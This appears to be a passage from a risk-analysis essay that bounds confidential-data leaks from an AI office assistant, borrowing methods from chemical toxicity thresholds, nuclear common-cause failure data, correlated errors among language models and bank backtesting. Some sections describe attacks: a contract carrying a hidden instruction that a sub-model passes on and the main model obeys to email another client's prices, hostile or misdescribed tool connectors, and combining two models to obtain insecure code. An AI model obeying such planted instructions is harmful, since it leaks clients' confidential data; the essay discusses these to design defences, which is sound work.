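Some chemicals have less than a hundredfold margin at the limit. In class III, 24 of the 448 chemicals had no-effect levels below the 5th percentile, and their margins at 90 micrograms a day ranged from about 3-fold to 90-fold. All 24 were pesticides, drugs or industrial chemicals, including the insecticide chlordane, whose no-effect level was a third of the 5th percentile. Using the 1st percentile instead would have lowered the limit to about 20 micrograms a day.

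Munro and colleagues took the percentiles from a curve fitted to the data, which they considered more cautious overall. For class III it was less cautious, because the 5th percentile calculated without the curve was 0.12, which would have lowered the limit to 72 micrograms.

Class II has a more obvious weakness, which is that it contains only 28 chemicals, fewer than half of the 59 needed for the sample of mail connectors. A random sample of 28 has a 24% chance (0.95^28) of missing the worst 5% altogether. In 2012 EFSA's scientists recommended treating class II chemicals as class III because class II was based on so few chemicals. A later workshop with the World Health Organization recommended keeping class II for the time being, and the 2019 guidance kept it.

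The chemicals weren't a random sample either, but here the bias probably makes the limits more cautious. Munro and colleagues point out that regulators and toxicologists often choose a chemical for extensive testing because its structure looks suspicious.

### One chemical from structure to decision

*Integrative Assessment of Glycyrrhiza uralensis Extract in Cosmetics Using HPLC Analysis* (2025) applies the class III limit to two substances from liquorice root in a face cream. One of them, liquiritin, makes up 0.011% of the cream.

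Under the EFSA procedure, an assessor first looks for toxicity data on liquiritin or a close relative, and checks that liquiritin isn't on the list of exclusions. The assessor then uses more than one piece of evidence to judge whether it might react with DNA. If it might, the limit is 0.15 micrograms a day. If not, the assessor checks whether it is an organophosphate or a carbamate, two groups that include many insecticides and have a limit of 18 micrograms a day. Liquiritin contains only carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, so it belongs to neither group.

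The last step is to assign the structural class. The liquorice researchers used Toxtree, a free program that works through Cramer's questions, and it put liquiritin in class III. They assumed that a person applies 1.54 grams of cream a day and absorbs half the liquiritin in it, which comes to about 85 micrograms, just under the limit of 90. The other substance, glycyrrhizin, makes up 0.015% of the cream and comes to about 116 micrograms, which is over the limit. Glycyrrhizin isn't necessarily harmful at that dose, but the assessor can't rule out harm using the threshold alone and needs evidence about glycyrrhizin itself.

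The result for liquiritin depends heavily on the exposure estimate, since a user who applied 10% more cream would exceed the limit. The two substances also reach the skin together, at a combined 200 micrograms a day. For mixtures with a fully known composition, More and colleagues recommend assuming at first that doses add up, in which case the pair would fail. They also want the exposure estimate to cover heavy consumers and, where possible, every source of the substance.

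The same limit on intake can allow very different concentrations in food. Kroes, Renwick and colleagues (2004), in *Structure-based thresholds of toxicological concern (TTC)*, calculate that a person takes in 90 micrograms of a substance a day if all their food and drink contains 30 micrograms per kilogram. If the substance occurs in only one food, and the person eats 100 grams of that food a day, the concentration could be 900 micrograms per kilogram for the same intake.

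### Exclusions and lower limits

Kroes and colleagues set the limit of 0.15 micrograms for DNA-reactive substances after analysing 730 chemicals that cause cancer in animals. They started from the dose that gave tumours to half the animals and drew a straight line down to a lifetime risk of one in a million, a 500,000-fold reduction. This is a cautious method because it ignores the body's ability to repair DNA. Even so, many members of a few groups exceeded a risk of one in a million at 0.15 micrograms a day:

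| Group | Chemicals above a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|
| Aflatoxin-like substances | 5 of 5 |
| Azoxy compounds | 4 of 5 |
| N-nitroso compounds | 47 of 105 |
| Steroids | 5 of 11 |
| Dioxins and dibenzofurans | 2 of 5 |
| All other structural groups | 23 of 512 |

The five named groups make up a fifth of these chemicals but account for 63 of the 86 that exceed the risk. Without exclusions, the limit would fail for 13% of the chemicals in the table. Excluding the five groups reduces this to 4.5%, so a regulator who adopted the 0.15 microgram limit without the exclusions would provide much less protection. The calculation probably overstates the danger from steroids and dioxins, since Kroes and colleagues believe that these cause cancer only above a certain dose, but the other three groups account for 56 of the 63 chemicals.

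EFSA now excludes chemicals from the default limits for two reasons. Some, such as steroids and the most potent carcinogens, have special properties, and EFSA has added benzidines to this group. Others, including proteins, metals and nanomaterials, have no counterparts in the data behind the limits. EFSA added organosilicon compounds to the exclusion list in 2019 because Munro's data contained none. It also removed hydrazines from the list, since only 2 of the 57 tested exceeded the one-in-a-million risk.

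Substances that build up in the body are on the list because a small daily intake can lead to a large dose over time. People clear dioxins from their bodies much more slowly than rats do, and Kroes and colleagues conclude that the usual safety margin is too small to cover the difference. An AI tool that keeps data between tasks raises a similar problem. A search service that receives one harmless detail about a contract in each query may eventually reconstruct the whole contract, so a leak rate per task would understate the total leaked.

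### Checks against newer data

The most dangerous error in sorting chemicals is to put a toxic one in a class with a high limit. Kroes and colleagues looked for such errors in Munro's data. Three of the 137 class I chemicals had no-effect levels below the 5th percentile for class II, and one of these was also below the 5th percentile for class III. No class II chemical was below the 5th percentile for class III. Toxtree's developers later offered five extra rules to reclassify several toxic chemicals that the original questions had put in class I or II. More and colleagues caution that different programs and experts can still put the same chemical in different classes.

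Most attempts to recalculate the limits have given similar results. More and colleagues list eight studies with additional data and say the studies' values generally agree with Munro's. *AI redefine untargeted metabolomics* (2026) reports that an international workshop in 2025 reaffirmed the limits, but the workshop's paper is still in preparation, so outsiders can't yet judge the evidence.

*Threshold of Toxicological Concern*, an update on carcinogens that don't act by damaging DNA, examines 137 of these substances. Removing steroids and chemicals that might accumulate left 90 in class III, with a 5th percentile of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, a third of Munro's figure. The paper still arrives at a limit of 2 micrograms per kilogram a day, slightly above the usual 1.5. Dividing 0.05 milligrams by 100 would give only 0.5 micrograms, so the researchers appear to have used a smaller safety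 margin, which makes the comparison less reassuring than their conclusion suggests. However, the sample was a harsh one, because it contained only chemicals known to cause cancer.

In the largest recent check, the FDA tested its successor to Cramer's questions on 1,241 further substances, bringing the total to 3,141 (Stice 2025, *The Expanded Decision Tree*). The new tree has six classes, with limits from 385 micrograms per kilogram a day for class I down to 0.00053 for class VI.

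After the FDA added the new data and revised some questions, the limits for classes I to III fell by 4% to 14%, and the limit for class IV stayed the same. The limits for classes V and VI, which contain the most toxic chemicals, rose by 68% and 77%. The limit for class VI is based on only 70 chemicals, so it could change again with more data.

Two outside chemists classified the new substances, and 87% and 91% of their answers were correct. For each chemist, unclear questions caused errors on 6% of the substances, and the other errors were the chemist's own mistakes. The published error rates don't separate mistakes that made a chemical look too safe from those that made it look too dangerous.

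The exercise revealed one fault that led the tree to underrate some powerful toxins. Its questions came in a fixed order, so these toxins received a mild classification at an early question and never reached the later one meant to catch them. The FDA added cross-checks so that a chemical's most toxic feature determines its class. A simple rule can also be too strict. A scientist who reviewed the tree for the FDA noted that a suspicious feature may be buried within a molecule and unrelated to its activity.

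Stice reports that none of the 2,757 chemicals with a no-effect level had a level below the limit for its class. This is a weak test. Each limit is the 5th percentile of the class's no-effect levels divided by 100, so a chemical would fail only if it were more than 100 times as toxic as one at the 5th percentile. Many of the same chemicals were also used to set the limits. It would be more useful to count the chemicals whose no-effect level is less than 100 times the limit, which should be about 5% of each class.

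The new classes also show how much the older scheme relies on its exclusions. The 5th percentile no-effect level for class VI is about 0.053 micrograms per kilogram a day. If a chemical with that no-effect level were placed in the old class III, the limit of 1.5 micrograms per kilogram would allow a daily dose 28 times as high. Only an exclusion or one of the lower limits could prevent this.

All of these checks compare the limits with animal studies, not with harm in people. According to *Developing an internal threshold of toxicological concern (iTTC)*, 489 of Munro's 613 no-effect levels came from rats. The checks therefore give good evidence that the limits describe a typical set of animal results, but little evidence about whether a margin of 100 is the right size.

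### What a similar scheme for AI tools would need

A default limit for AI tools would need a reference set of tested tools, tool classes that predict harm, a measure of exposure and a list of exclusions. Operators already have some of these, but the reference set is the hardest to supply. Surveys of MCP servers can't replace it because they count flaws rather than leaks.

Chemical data can't be assumed to transfer even between neighbouring fields. *Characterization of medical device constituents* (2025) found no suitable limit for medical device chemicals that lack toxicity data and may cause harms other than cancer. It presents a new database and separate limits for different lengths of exposure. Similarly, leak rates for coding tools would be a poor basis for a limit on mail connectors.

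Someone would also have to show that the classes predict harm. Munro's classes did, because their no-effect levels differed clearly. Suppliers write the descriptions and any safety annotations for their own AI tools, and independent scanners aren't yet a dependable alternative because the three in the skills study rarely agreed. Classes based on what a tool can read and send would be a sensible starting point, but testers would still have to check that tools with wider access leak more often.

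Exposure is easier to estimate because the operator's logs show the share of tasks that load a tool's description or call the tool. This is the share *u* in the crude bound used for the inventory. Operators can also write a list of exclusions now, which might include tools that run arbitrary commands, change permissions, install other tools, keep data between tasks or contain a complete assistant. Meta's Rule of Two already works somewhat like an exclusion, because it bars an unsupervised assistant from combining three risky properties.

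Together, the four parts would set a limit on use. Suppose testers measure 59 randomly chosen mail connectors and find that the worst leaks in 1 of 1,000 calls. With a safety margin of 10, the default rate for the class is 1 in 100. If the firm allows an untested connector 1% of the firm's risk limit, or 1 leak in 100,000 tasks, that connector can handle 1 in 1,000 tasks. Using it in a tenth of tasks would exceed the limit a hundredfold, so the firm would have to test that particular connector. With the chemists' margin of 100, the connector could handle only 1 in 10,000 tasks.

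This calculation works for accidental leaks but not for attacks. Publishing a limit doesn't change a molecule, but an attacker can read the rules and look for a tool that operators are unlikely to test. A dishonest supplier could describe a risky tool so that it falls into a mild class, or split it into forty smaller tools that each stay under the limit.

An attacker may also be able to make the model call the connector on every task, so the firm would have to enforce the usage limit of 1 in 1,000 tasks outside the model. Even then, a hostile connector could leak every time it was used, or in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. That is the firm's entire risk limit and 100 times the connector's allowed share. To stay within that share without isolating the connector, the firm could use it in only 1 of every 100,000 tasks.

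## Adding the bounds up for the whole system

The risk limit of 1 leak in 1,000 tasks applies to the whole office assistant, so the firm has to combine the bounds on the assistant's parts. Adding them is safe no matter how the parts depend on one another. Multiplying them gives much lower figures, but it is valid only if the parts fail independently, which programs and AI models often don't.

### Two rules that hold under any dependence

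The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances. For two events,

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

Suppose the summarising sub-model and the search plugin each leak in 3 of 10,000 tasks. Then 6 tasks in 10,000 have a leak if the two never leak in the same task, and only 3 do if they always leak together. Any overlap makes the true figure lower than the sum, so the firm can use the sum as an upper bound without knowing how much overlap there is.

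The chance that two events both occur is at most the smaller of their chances:

P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

This rule applies to safeguards in a row, where a secret gets out only if every safeguard misses it. Suppose the firm puts two filters on outgoing mail, and each misses 1% of the messages that contain a secret. If the filters fail independently, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 of those messages, or 1 in 10,000. If they miss the same messages, the second filter adds nothing and 1 in 100 gets through. Without evidence about how much their misses overlap, only the 1 in 100 is a bound.

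The truth usually lies between these extremes. In a *common-cause failure*, several components fail together for one shared reason. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta factor model, which an NRC handbook describes as useful when data on shared failures are scarce. It splits a component's failure probability *q* into a share *β* that strikes the whole group at once and a remainder that strikes each component separately. Both filters then miss a message with a probability of about

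*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

With *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 1,000.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Secrets that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 11 in 10,000 |
| All | 100 in 10,000 |

Even a 1% share gives double the figure for independent filters. With a 10% share, the common cause produces more than 90% of the joint misses, so removing what the filters share would help much more than slightly improving each one separately.

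### Separately written programs that failed together

Some engineers have tried to make failures independent by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. The versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of an older, heavily tested program.

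Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. On two of those tests, eight versions failed together.

Some pairs did far worse than this average. Version 8 failed 323 times, and version 20, from the other university, failed on all of those tests. Independent versions with the same failure rates would have shared about 0.3 failures. A designer who relied on version 20 to catch version 8's errors would have gained nothing, so the worst case that the second rule allows can occur in practice. Other pairs were close to independent. Versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, compared with an expected 11.

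The shared faults came from similar mistakes on difficult parts of the problem. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that either 0 or 180 degrees would indicate a line. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson blame a poor understanding of geometry and found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the shared faults.

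The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent. Several versions could still be more reliable than one. The question matters again because AI models have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with producing many versions of a program. If the firm asks two AI models to write its query builder from the same instructions, it should expect some of the same mistakes in both.

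### Common causes in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have collected decades of data on shared failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations* (Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 1998) analysed US plant records from 1980 to 1995. On average, 4.25% of failure events affected two components, and the share ranged from about 0.8% to 9.8% for most combinations of component and system. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists 4.7% for pairs of components in that period and 1.8% to 4.1% in later estimates. The 10% share assumed for the two mail filters is therefore near the top of the range for nuclear hardware.

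That doesn't make 10% a cautious figure for software. Pumps and valves also wear out one at a time, which keeps the shared portion of their failures low, but software doesn't wear out. Two copies of the same program will usually fail together on the same input, as the main and backup units on Ariane 5 did.

Many of the nuclear cases came from maintenance, design changes and human error. In one example from Marshall and colleagues, workers drained the fuel tanks of all the emergency diesel generators at the same time for a chemistry check. Buying different equipment doesn't remove every shared cause. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, according to the NRC handbook. Similarly, two mail filters from different suppliers could both fail on a certain file format if they use the same document converter and it can't read that format.

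The shared portion also depends on the cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that for environmental causes, such as debris or abnormal temperatures, the shared portion is two to three times the general figure. An attack on the office assistant is more like these causes than like wear, because the same hostile message reaches every filter. Estimates are also getting harder because there are fewer events to base them on. In the paper's data, US plants had 164 common-cause events between 1997 and 2001 but only 13 between 2017 and 2020, and all components failed completely in only two of the 13.

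### Correlated errors among language models

Using AI models from different companies may not prevent failures with a common cause, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

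Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. This may be partly because the questions that good models still miss are unusually hard or badly worded. Brand names were an unreliable guide to differences between models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

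*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If 15 independent models were each wrong half the time, they would all be wrong on about 1 question in 33,000.

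At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This suggests that holding back a message whenever any of the firm's filters flags it would work better than having the filters vote. A secret would then escape only if every filter missed it, but the system would also hold back every harmless message that any filter wrongly flagged.

A model's confidence doesn't reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models tested were highly consistent in the wrong answers they shared. All four models got 6 of 46 science questions wrong. The sample is small, and the researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

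None of these percentages can directly replace *β* in the formula. Kim and colleagues measured how often models agree when both are wrong, which doesn't show how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two by dividing the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Two filters that can only pass or block a message always agree when both are wrong, so the firm needs the rate at which both miss.

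The firm can measure the joint miss rate by running both filters on the same 30,000 test messages, each containing a secret. Suppose each filter misses 300 messages, including 30 that both miss. The joint miss rate is then 1 in 1,000, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1.4 in 1,000, and the firm doesn't have to assume a value for *β*. The test messages still have to resemble the ones an attacker would send.

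Correlated errors can also make the tests behind a bound unreliable. Kim and colleagues found that an AI model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. If the firm uses an AI model to decide whether a summary reveals a secret, the judge may miss the same secrets as the sub-model. The firm should therefore have people check a random sample of the summaries that the judge passed.

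### The office assistant's total

A leak from any part of the office assistant counts against its risk limit, so the firm adds the bounds. The limit is 10 leaks per 10,000 tasks. On the same scale, the bounds are 2 for the main model, 3 for the sub-model, 3 for the search plugin and 10 for the email connector after the shorter trial of 3,000 calls. The total is 18, which is over the limit.

| Part | First total | After 30,000 connector calls | With joint 95% confidence | After 25,000 isolation trials |
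|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Summarising sub-model | 3 | 3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Search plugin | 3 | 3 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Email connector | 10 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Total | 18 | 9 | 12.3 | 9.8 |

Extending the connector's trial to 30,000 calls lowers its bound from 10 to 1 and the total to 9. The firm could get the same total without more testing by limiting the connector to a tenth of tasks, since the bound of 10 assumes one call in every task.

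The total of 9 looks acceptable, but it relies on three separate trials, of the main model, the plugin's isolation and the connector. Each gives an upper limit with a 5% chance of being too low. By the sum rule, the chance that at least one of the three is too low could be as high as 15%. To reduce this to 5%, the firm can allow each limit a third of the 5%. For a trial of *n* tasks without a leak, the equation behind the rule of three becomes

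(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05/3,

which gives *p* ≈ ln 60/*n* ≈ 4.09/*n* in place of 3/*n*. Assuming that the three trials are independent would lower the 4.09 only to 4.08, so the firm loses almost nothing by using the sum rule here.

The main model's bound is now 4.09/15,000, or 2.7 in 10,000. The sub-model's bound is still 1.5 times as high, and the other two bounds rise in the same way, which brings the total to 12.3 in 10,000. Running 25,000 isolation trials instead of 10,000, with no escapes, lowers the plugin's bound to 1.6 in 10,000 and the total to 9.8 in 10,000.

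Running about 8,400 more tasks on the main model would have lowered the total as much as the 15,000 extra isolation trials, because the sub-model's bound is based on the main model's result and both bounds would have fallen. The isolation trials may still take less work, because a program can detect an escape from isolation by comparing words, while a person has to judge whether the main model's answers reveal a secret.

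The 95% confidence doesn't cover the sub-model's margin of 1.5. With the margin included, the firm can claim only about 90% confidence in the total. Each figure's limitations also apply to the total. For example, the connector's bound covers only accidental leaks by a connector from an honest supplier, so the total doesn't cover a hostile supplier.

A low total also doesn't rule out many leaks at once. A total of 9.8 in 10,000 means that 10,000 tasks will have, on average, at most about ten leaks. If the leaks are independent, they will be scattered over time. If they share a cause, such as a corrupted address book, there may be none for months and then a hundred in an afternoon. The long-run rate can be the same in both cases, so a firm that cares about the size of a single incident needs a separate limit on it, such as a cap on the messages the assistant can send in an hour.

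### Leaks that need two components

The sum rule covers only the events in the sum. Each bound in the table is for leaks that one part causes, so the total omits leaks that need two parts. For example, a client's contract might contain a hidden instruction to send that client another client's prices. The summarising sub-model copies the instruction into its summary, the main model follows it, and the email connector delivers the message to an approved address.

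Every component could appear safe when tested separately. The summary contained an instruction but no secret, and the connector sent the message to the recipient it was given, which counted as success in its trial. The rule about the smaller of two chances doesn't help either, because neither component did anything that would count as a failure in its own trial. Without further evidence, we can bound such leaks only by how often the two components work on the same task. If they do so on 5% of tasks, the bound is 500 in 10,000, which is 50 times the entire risk limit.

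Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, measured a large effect of this kind in models that are now several generations old. An attacker seeking working code with a deliberate security flaw never got it from Claude 3 Opus alone, and got it from Llama 2 70B alone in at most 3.3% of cases. Using both models together, the attacker succeeded in 42.7% of cases, about 13 times the sum of the separate rates. This does not contradict the sum rule, because the single-model tests measured only what each model would do alone, not what an attacker could do with both.

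The effect varied a lot between pairs. Mixtral 8x7B produced such code in 25.3% of cases alone and 24.3% with Claude 3 Haiku, so combining those two gave no advantage. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 graded the results and another AI model wrote the programming questions, but grading errors would have to be very large to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. The study concerned people misusing models from different developers, whereas the firm is worried about leaks within one product, but testing each part alone has the same weakness in both situations.

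Researchers have since extended the problem to tools. *STAC* (2025) and *AgentLAB* (2026) test AI agents with sequences of tool calls that look harmless one at a time but cause harm together. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) attributes some of these weaknesses to systems that pass one tool's output into the next call without checking it.

Wisakanto and colleagues consider standard reliability calculations insufficient for AI because an AI system can also fail in ways that nobody listed. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the office assistant's total covers every failure. The total is still useful as a necessary condition, because an assistant whose listed leaks alone may exceed the limit hasn't been shown to meet it.

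The total of 9.8 leaves the firm room for only 0.2 leaks in 10,000 tasks, or 1 in 50,000, from all the leaks missing from the list together. To show by testing that they are this rare, the firm would have to run 150,000 tasks on the complete assistant without a leak. Blocking the dangerous combinations is more practical. For example, a small program outside the model could accept a recipient only if the employee named that person in the request. An instruction hidden in a contract could then no longer determine where a message goes, although it might still affect what the message says.

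If the firm can't block a combination, it can test the two components as one unit, using one definition of a leak for both. It should also run the isolation trials with the email connector switched on, so that the recorder can record any contract text emailed out because of a search result.

Running 3,000 ordinary tasks through the complete assistant is still a useful extra check, because the limit it gives covers accidental leaks that require two or more components. But ordinary tasks contain few attacks, so the trial would provide little evidence about attacks such as the contract with the hidden instruction.

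### When caution accumulates

Each bound in the total allows for bad luck in its own trial. Adding them allows for bad luck in every trial at once, which is much less likely. If all three leak rates were at their adjusted limits, each trial would have a 1 in 60 chance of finding no leaks, and the chance that all three would find none would be 1 in 216,000.

If the firm cares only about the total, it can avoid most of this extra caution by treating the three trials as one body of evidence. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the leak rates of the main model, the plugin's isolation and the connector. With the original 10,000 isolation trials, the chance of finding no leaks anywhere is at least 5% only if

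15,000*p*₁ + 10,000*p*₂ + 30,000*p*₃ ≤ 3.

The total leak rate is at most 2.5*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃, because the sub-model's bound adds another 1.5*p*₁. The highest total that fits the evidence occurs when the whole allowance goes to the main model, so that *p*₁ = 3/15,000 and the other two rates are zero. This gives 5 in 10,000, compared with 12.3 in 10,000 from adding the adjusted limits. With this bound, the firm wouldn't have needed the 15,000 extra isolation trials to get under its risk limit.

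The calculation requires independent trials and a method chosen in advance, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the margin of 1.5 is wrong. A single leak in any of the trials would raise the result to 7.9 in 10,000. The firm may still prefer the higher total from separate limits, even though that approach requires extra tests, because each limit remains valid if another component changes and needs a new trial.

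Adding up cautious bounds can also hide which component is riskiest, just as crude bounds can when the firm first ranks its components. The email connector accounted for 10 of the 18 units in the first total, but after 30,000 clean calls it had the lowest bound of the four. Since no trial found a leak, the bounds mostly reflect how many trials each component had and are little help in identifying which one leaks most. To find out, the firm needs tests hard enough to make the components fail, like the attacks it used to compare the sub-model with the main model.

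A large cautious figure also makes real changes harder to see. Suppose the firm has a best estimate of 0.1 for the plugin but keeps the connector at its first bound of 10. If an update makes the plugin ten times as leaky, its figure rises from 0.1 to 1, but the total for the two parts rises only from 10.1 to 11. The firm should therefore list its best estimates next to the bounds, and use the estimates to decide what to fix and the bounds to decide whether the assistant is safe enough to use.

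According to the NRC handbook, some nuclear plant models put the same generator in several overlapping groups to avoid underestimating common-cause failures, which can overstate the risk by counting the same failures more than once. The handbook generally recommends separate groups for generators that differ significantly, but calls this "nonconservative" because they may still share maintenance practices or surroundings. The firm has a similar choice if its main model and sub-model use the same document converter. It would overstate the total by counting the converter's faults under both models, and understate it by leaving them out because they belong to neither.

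An assumption that is cautious for one harm can be unsafe for another. For leaks, the cautious assumption is that the two mail filters miss the same messages. But a firm may also worry about work lost when the filters hold back harmless messages. If each filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and the system holds back anything either one flags, then it holds back 2% of harmless messages when the filters always flag the same ones. It holds back 4% when they never do. Assuming the filters behave alike therefore gives the worst case for leaks but the best case for lost work.

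Extra caution can increase the harm it was meant to prevent. If the firm switches off the email connector because of an inflated total, some employees may paste confidential contracts into a public chatbot and email the summaries themselves. The assistant's total wouldn't include those leaks.

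## Checking the bounds in use and withdrawing them

The office assistant's total of 9.8 leaks in 10,000 tasks holds only while the components, the barriers and the way staff work stay as they were during the trials. The firm therefore has to write down what each bound depends on and keep comparing the bounds with what happens in use.

### What the record of a bound contains

A record for the email connector could look like this:

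| Entry | Email connector |
|---|---|
| Harm | Confidential data reaching anyone except the named recipient |
| Figure | 1.4 in 10,000 tasks, with at most one call per task |
| Method | 30,000 trial calls without a leak |
| Assumptions | Honest supplier; trial messages resemble real ones; the recorder detects every leak |
| Version | The release used in the trial, with automatic updates off |
| Owner | A named employee who can switch the connector off |
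| Ends if | The version, the permissions or the mail server's rules change, or a leak occurs that nobody can explain |

The last entry is the easiest to leave out, but without it the figure tends to stay in the spreadsheet after the connector it describes has been removed. The list of assumptions also lets the firm find every bound that depends on a given assumption. If the recorder turns out to miss hidden copies, for example, the firm can see which other trials used it.

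Banks keep similar records for the models they use to estimate losses. American regulators updated their advice on this in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies plan to ask for information about such systems, according to the consultancy CRA's review, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

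Some of the advice would suit the office assistant anyway. The Federal Reserve recommends having a model's assumptions examined by experts who are independent of its developers and senior enough to force changes. At the firm, the team that wants the connector therefore shouldn't be the only one to approve its bound. If a bank urgently needs a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank may also give an immaterial model little attention, but should then monitor the conditions that could make it material. The firm's rarely used tools need the same monitoring, since a bound based on 1 use in 100,000 tasks fails once staff use the tool more often.

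### How banks count exceedances

An *exceedance* is a case in which the observed risk is higher than the bound. Banks have long counted exceedances by *backtesting*. Each day, a bank's model produces a *value at risk*, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank compares these daily figures with its results over the past 250 trading days, about a year.

The current international rules are in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*. A bank counts exceedances for its actual losses and again for hypothetical losses, which are those it would have made by holding the previous day's positions unchanged. The higher count applies. Traders who sell quickly on a bad day therefore can't hide a limit that was too low. The count determines a multiplier on the capital the bank must hold against trading losses:

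| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70, rising to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

Some rulebooks, including the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Backtesting*, still call the middle zone yellow. In the red zone, the supervisor may also ban the bank from using the model. The bank has to explain every exceedance, and a day with missing data counts as an exceedance.

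An accurate model has 2.5 exceedances a year on average, but it can have more by chance. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision calculates that exactly five occur in 6.7% of samples. By the same binomial calculation, five or more occur in about 11% of samples and ten or more in only about 1 in 4,000, so a bank in the red zone almost certainly has a faulty model.

A green result is much less informative. If the true rate of exceedances is 2% of days, twice the intended rate, the bank still has a 44% chance of being in the green zone. Four exceedances in 250 days are compatible with a true rate as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence.

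### Limits set in calm periods

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed how badly such limits can fail. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), weak rules had left banks with "insufficient levels of capital to absorb losses related to market risk". The Basel Committee rewrote its rules for trading risk as a result. The Commission's statement is about capital, which depends on more than the daily limit, but a simple calculation shows how a limit based on data from calm periods can fail.

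Suppose that daily results follow a normal distribution and that a bank sets its 99% limit from a calm year. The limit is then 2.33 standard deviations below the average. If the standard deviation doubles and the limit stays the same, the limit is only 1.16 of the new standard deviations below the average. Losses then exceed it on 12% of days, so the bank can expect about 31 exceedances in the next 250 days instead of 2.5. A limit based on the most recent year adjusts only gradually, because calm days make up most of its data for months. According to headlines on Risk.net's page *Non-modellable risk factors (NMRFs)*, breaches of the limit at NatWest Markets during a turbulent period for interest rates raised its risk-weighted assets, from which regulators calculate required capital.

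The count is also slow. At a rate of 12%, the bank takes about 80 trading days, or four months, to record ten exceedances and reach the red zone, and it may lose a great deal of money in that time.

If nobody attacked the office assistant last year, its logs also contain no evidence of how it behaves under attack. The firm should note in each record whether the data come from ordinary use, attacks or both. The firm also can't wait for a yearly count if an attacker is exploiting the same flaw every hour.

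### A charge for poorly observed risks

Banks also face risks for which they have little data. A *risk factor* is a price or rate that affects the value of a bank's holdings, such as the yield on a rarely traded bond. If the bank can't find enough real prices for a risk factor, the Basel rules classify it as *non-modellable*, and the bank must hold separate capital for it, based on a stress scenario. This requirement resembles a rate assigned by default to an untested component, because it applies when evidence is lacking and the bank can reduce it by finding more.

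The rules also limit when a bank can use this charge to excuse a failure of the model. A bank may disregard an exceedance caused by a non-modellable factor only if the charge for that factor is larger than the whole day's loss and its supervisor doesn't object. In an example from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a trading desk loses €1.5 million against a limit of €1 million. A charge of €0.8 million would cover the €0.5 million excess, but the exceedance still counts because the charge is smaller than the full loss.

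Banks complain that the charge is too high. ISDA, a trade association for the derivatives industry, objects that the rules don't let gains on one such factor offset losses on a similar one. They also assume a fixed correlation of 0.6 between most of these factors. For stress losses *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on, the combined charge is

√((0.6 × Σ*S*)² + (1 − 0.6²) × Σ*S*²).

Ten factors with stress losses of €10 million each give a charge of €65 million. Adding the losses, as the firm does with its leak bounds, would give €100 million, while treating them as independent would give €32 million. ISDA wants a correlation of 0.25, which would give €40 million.

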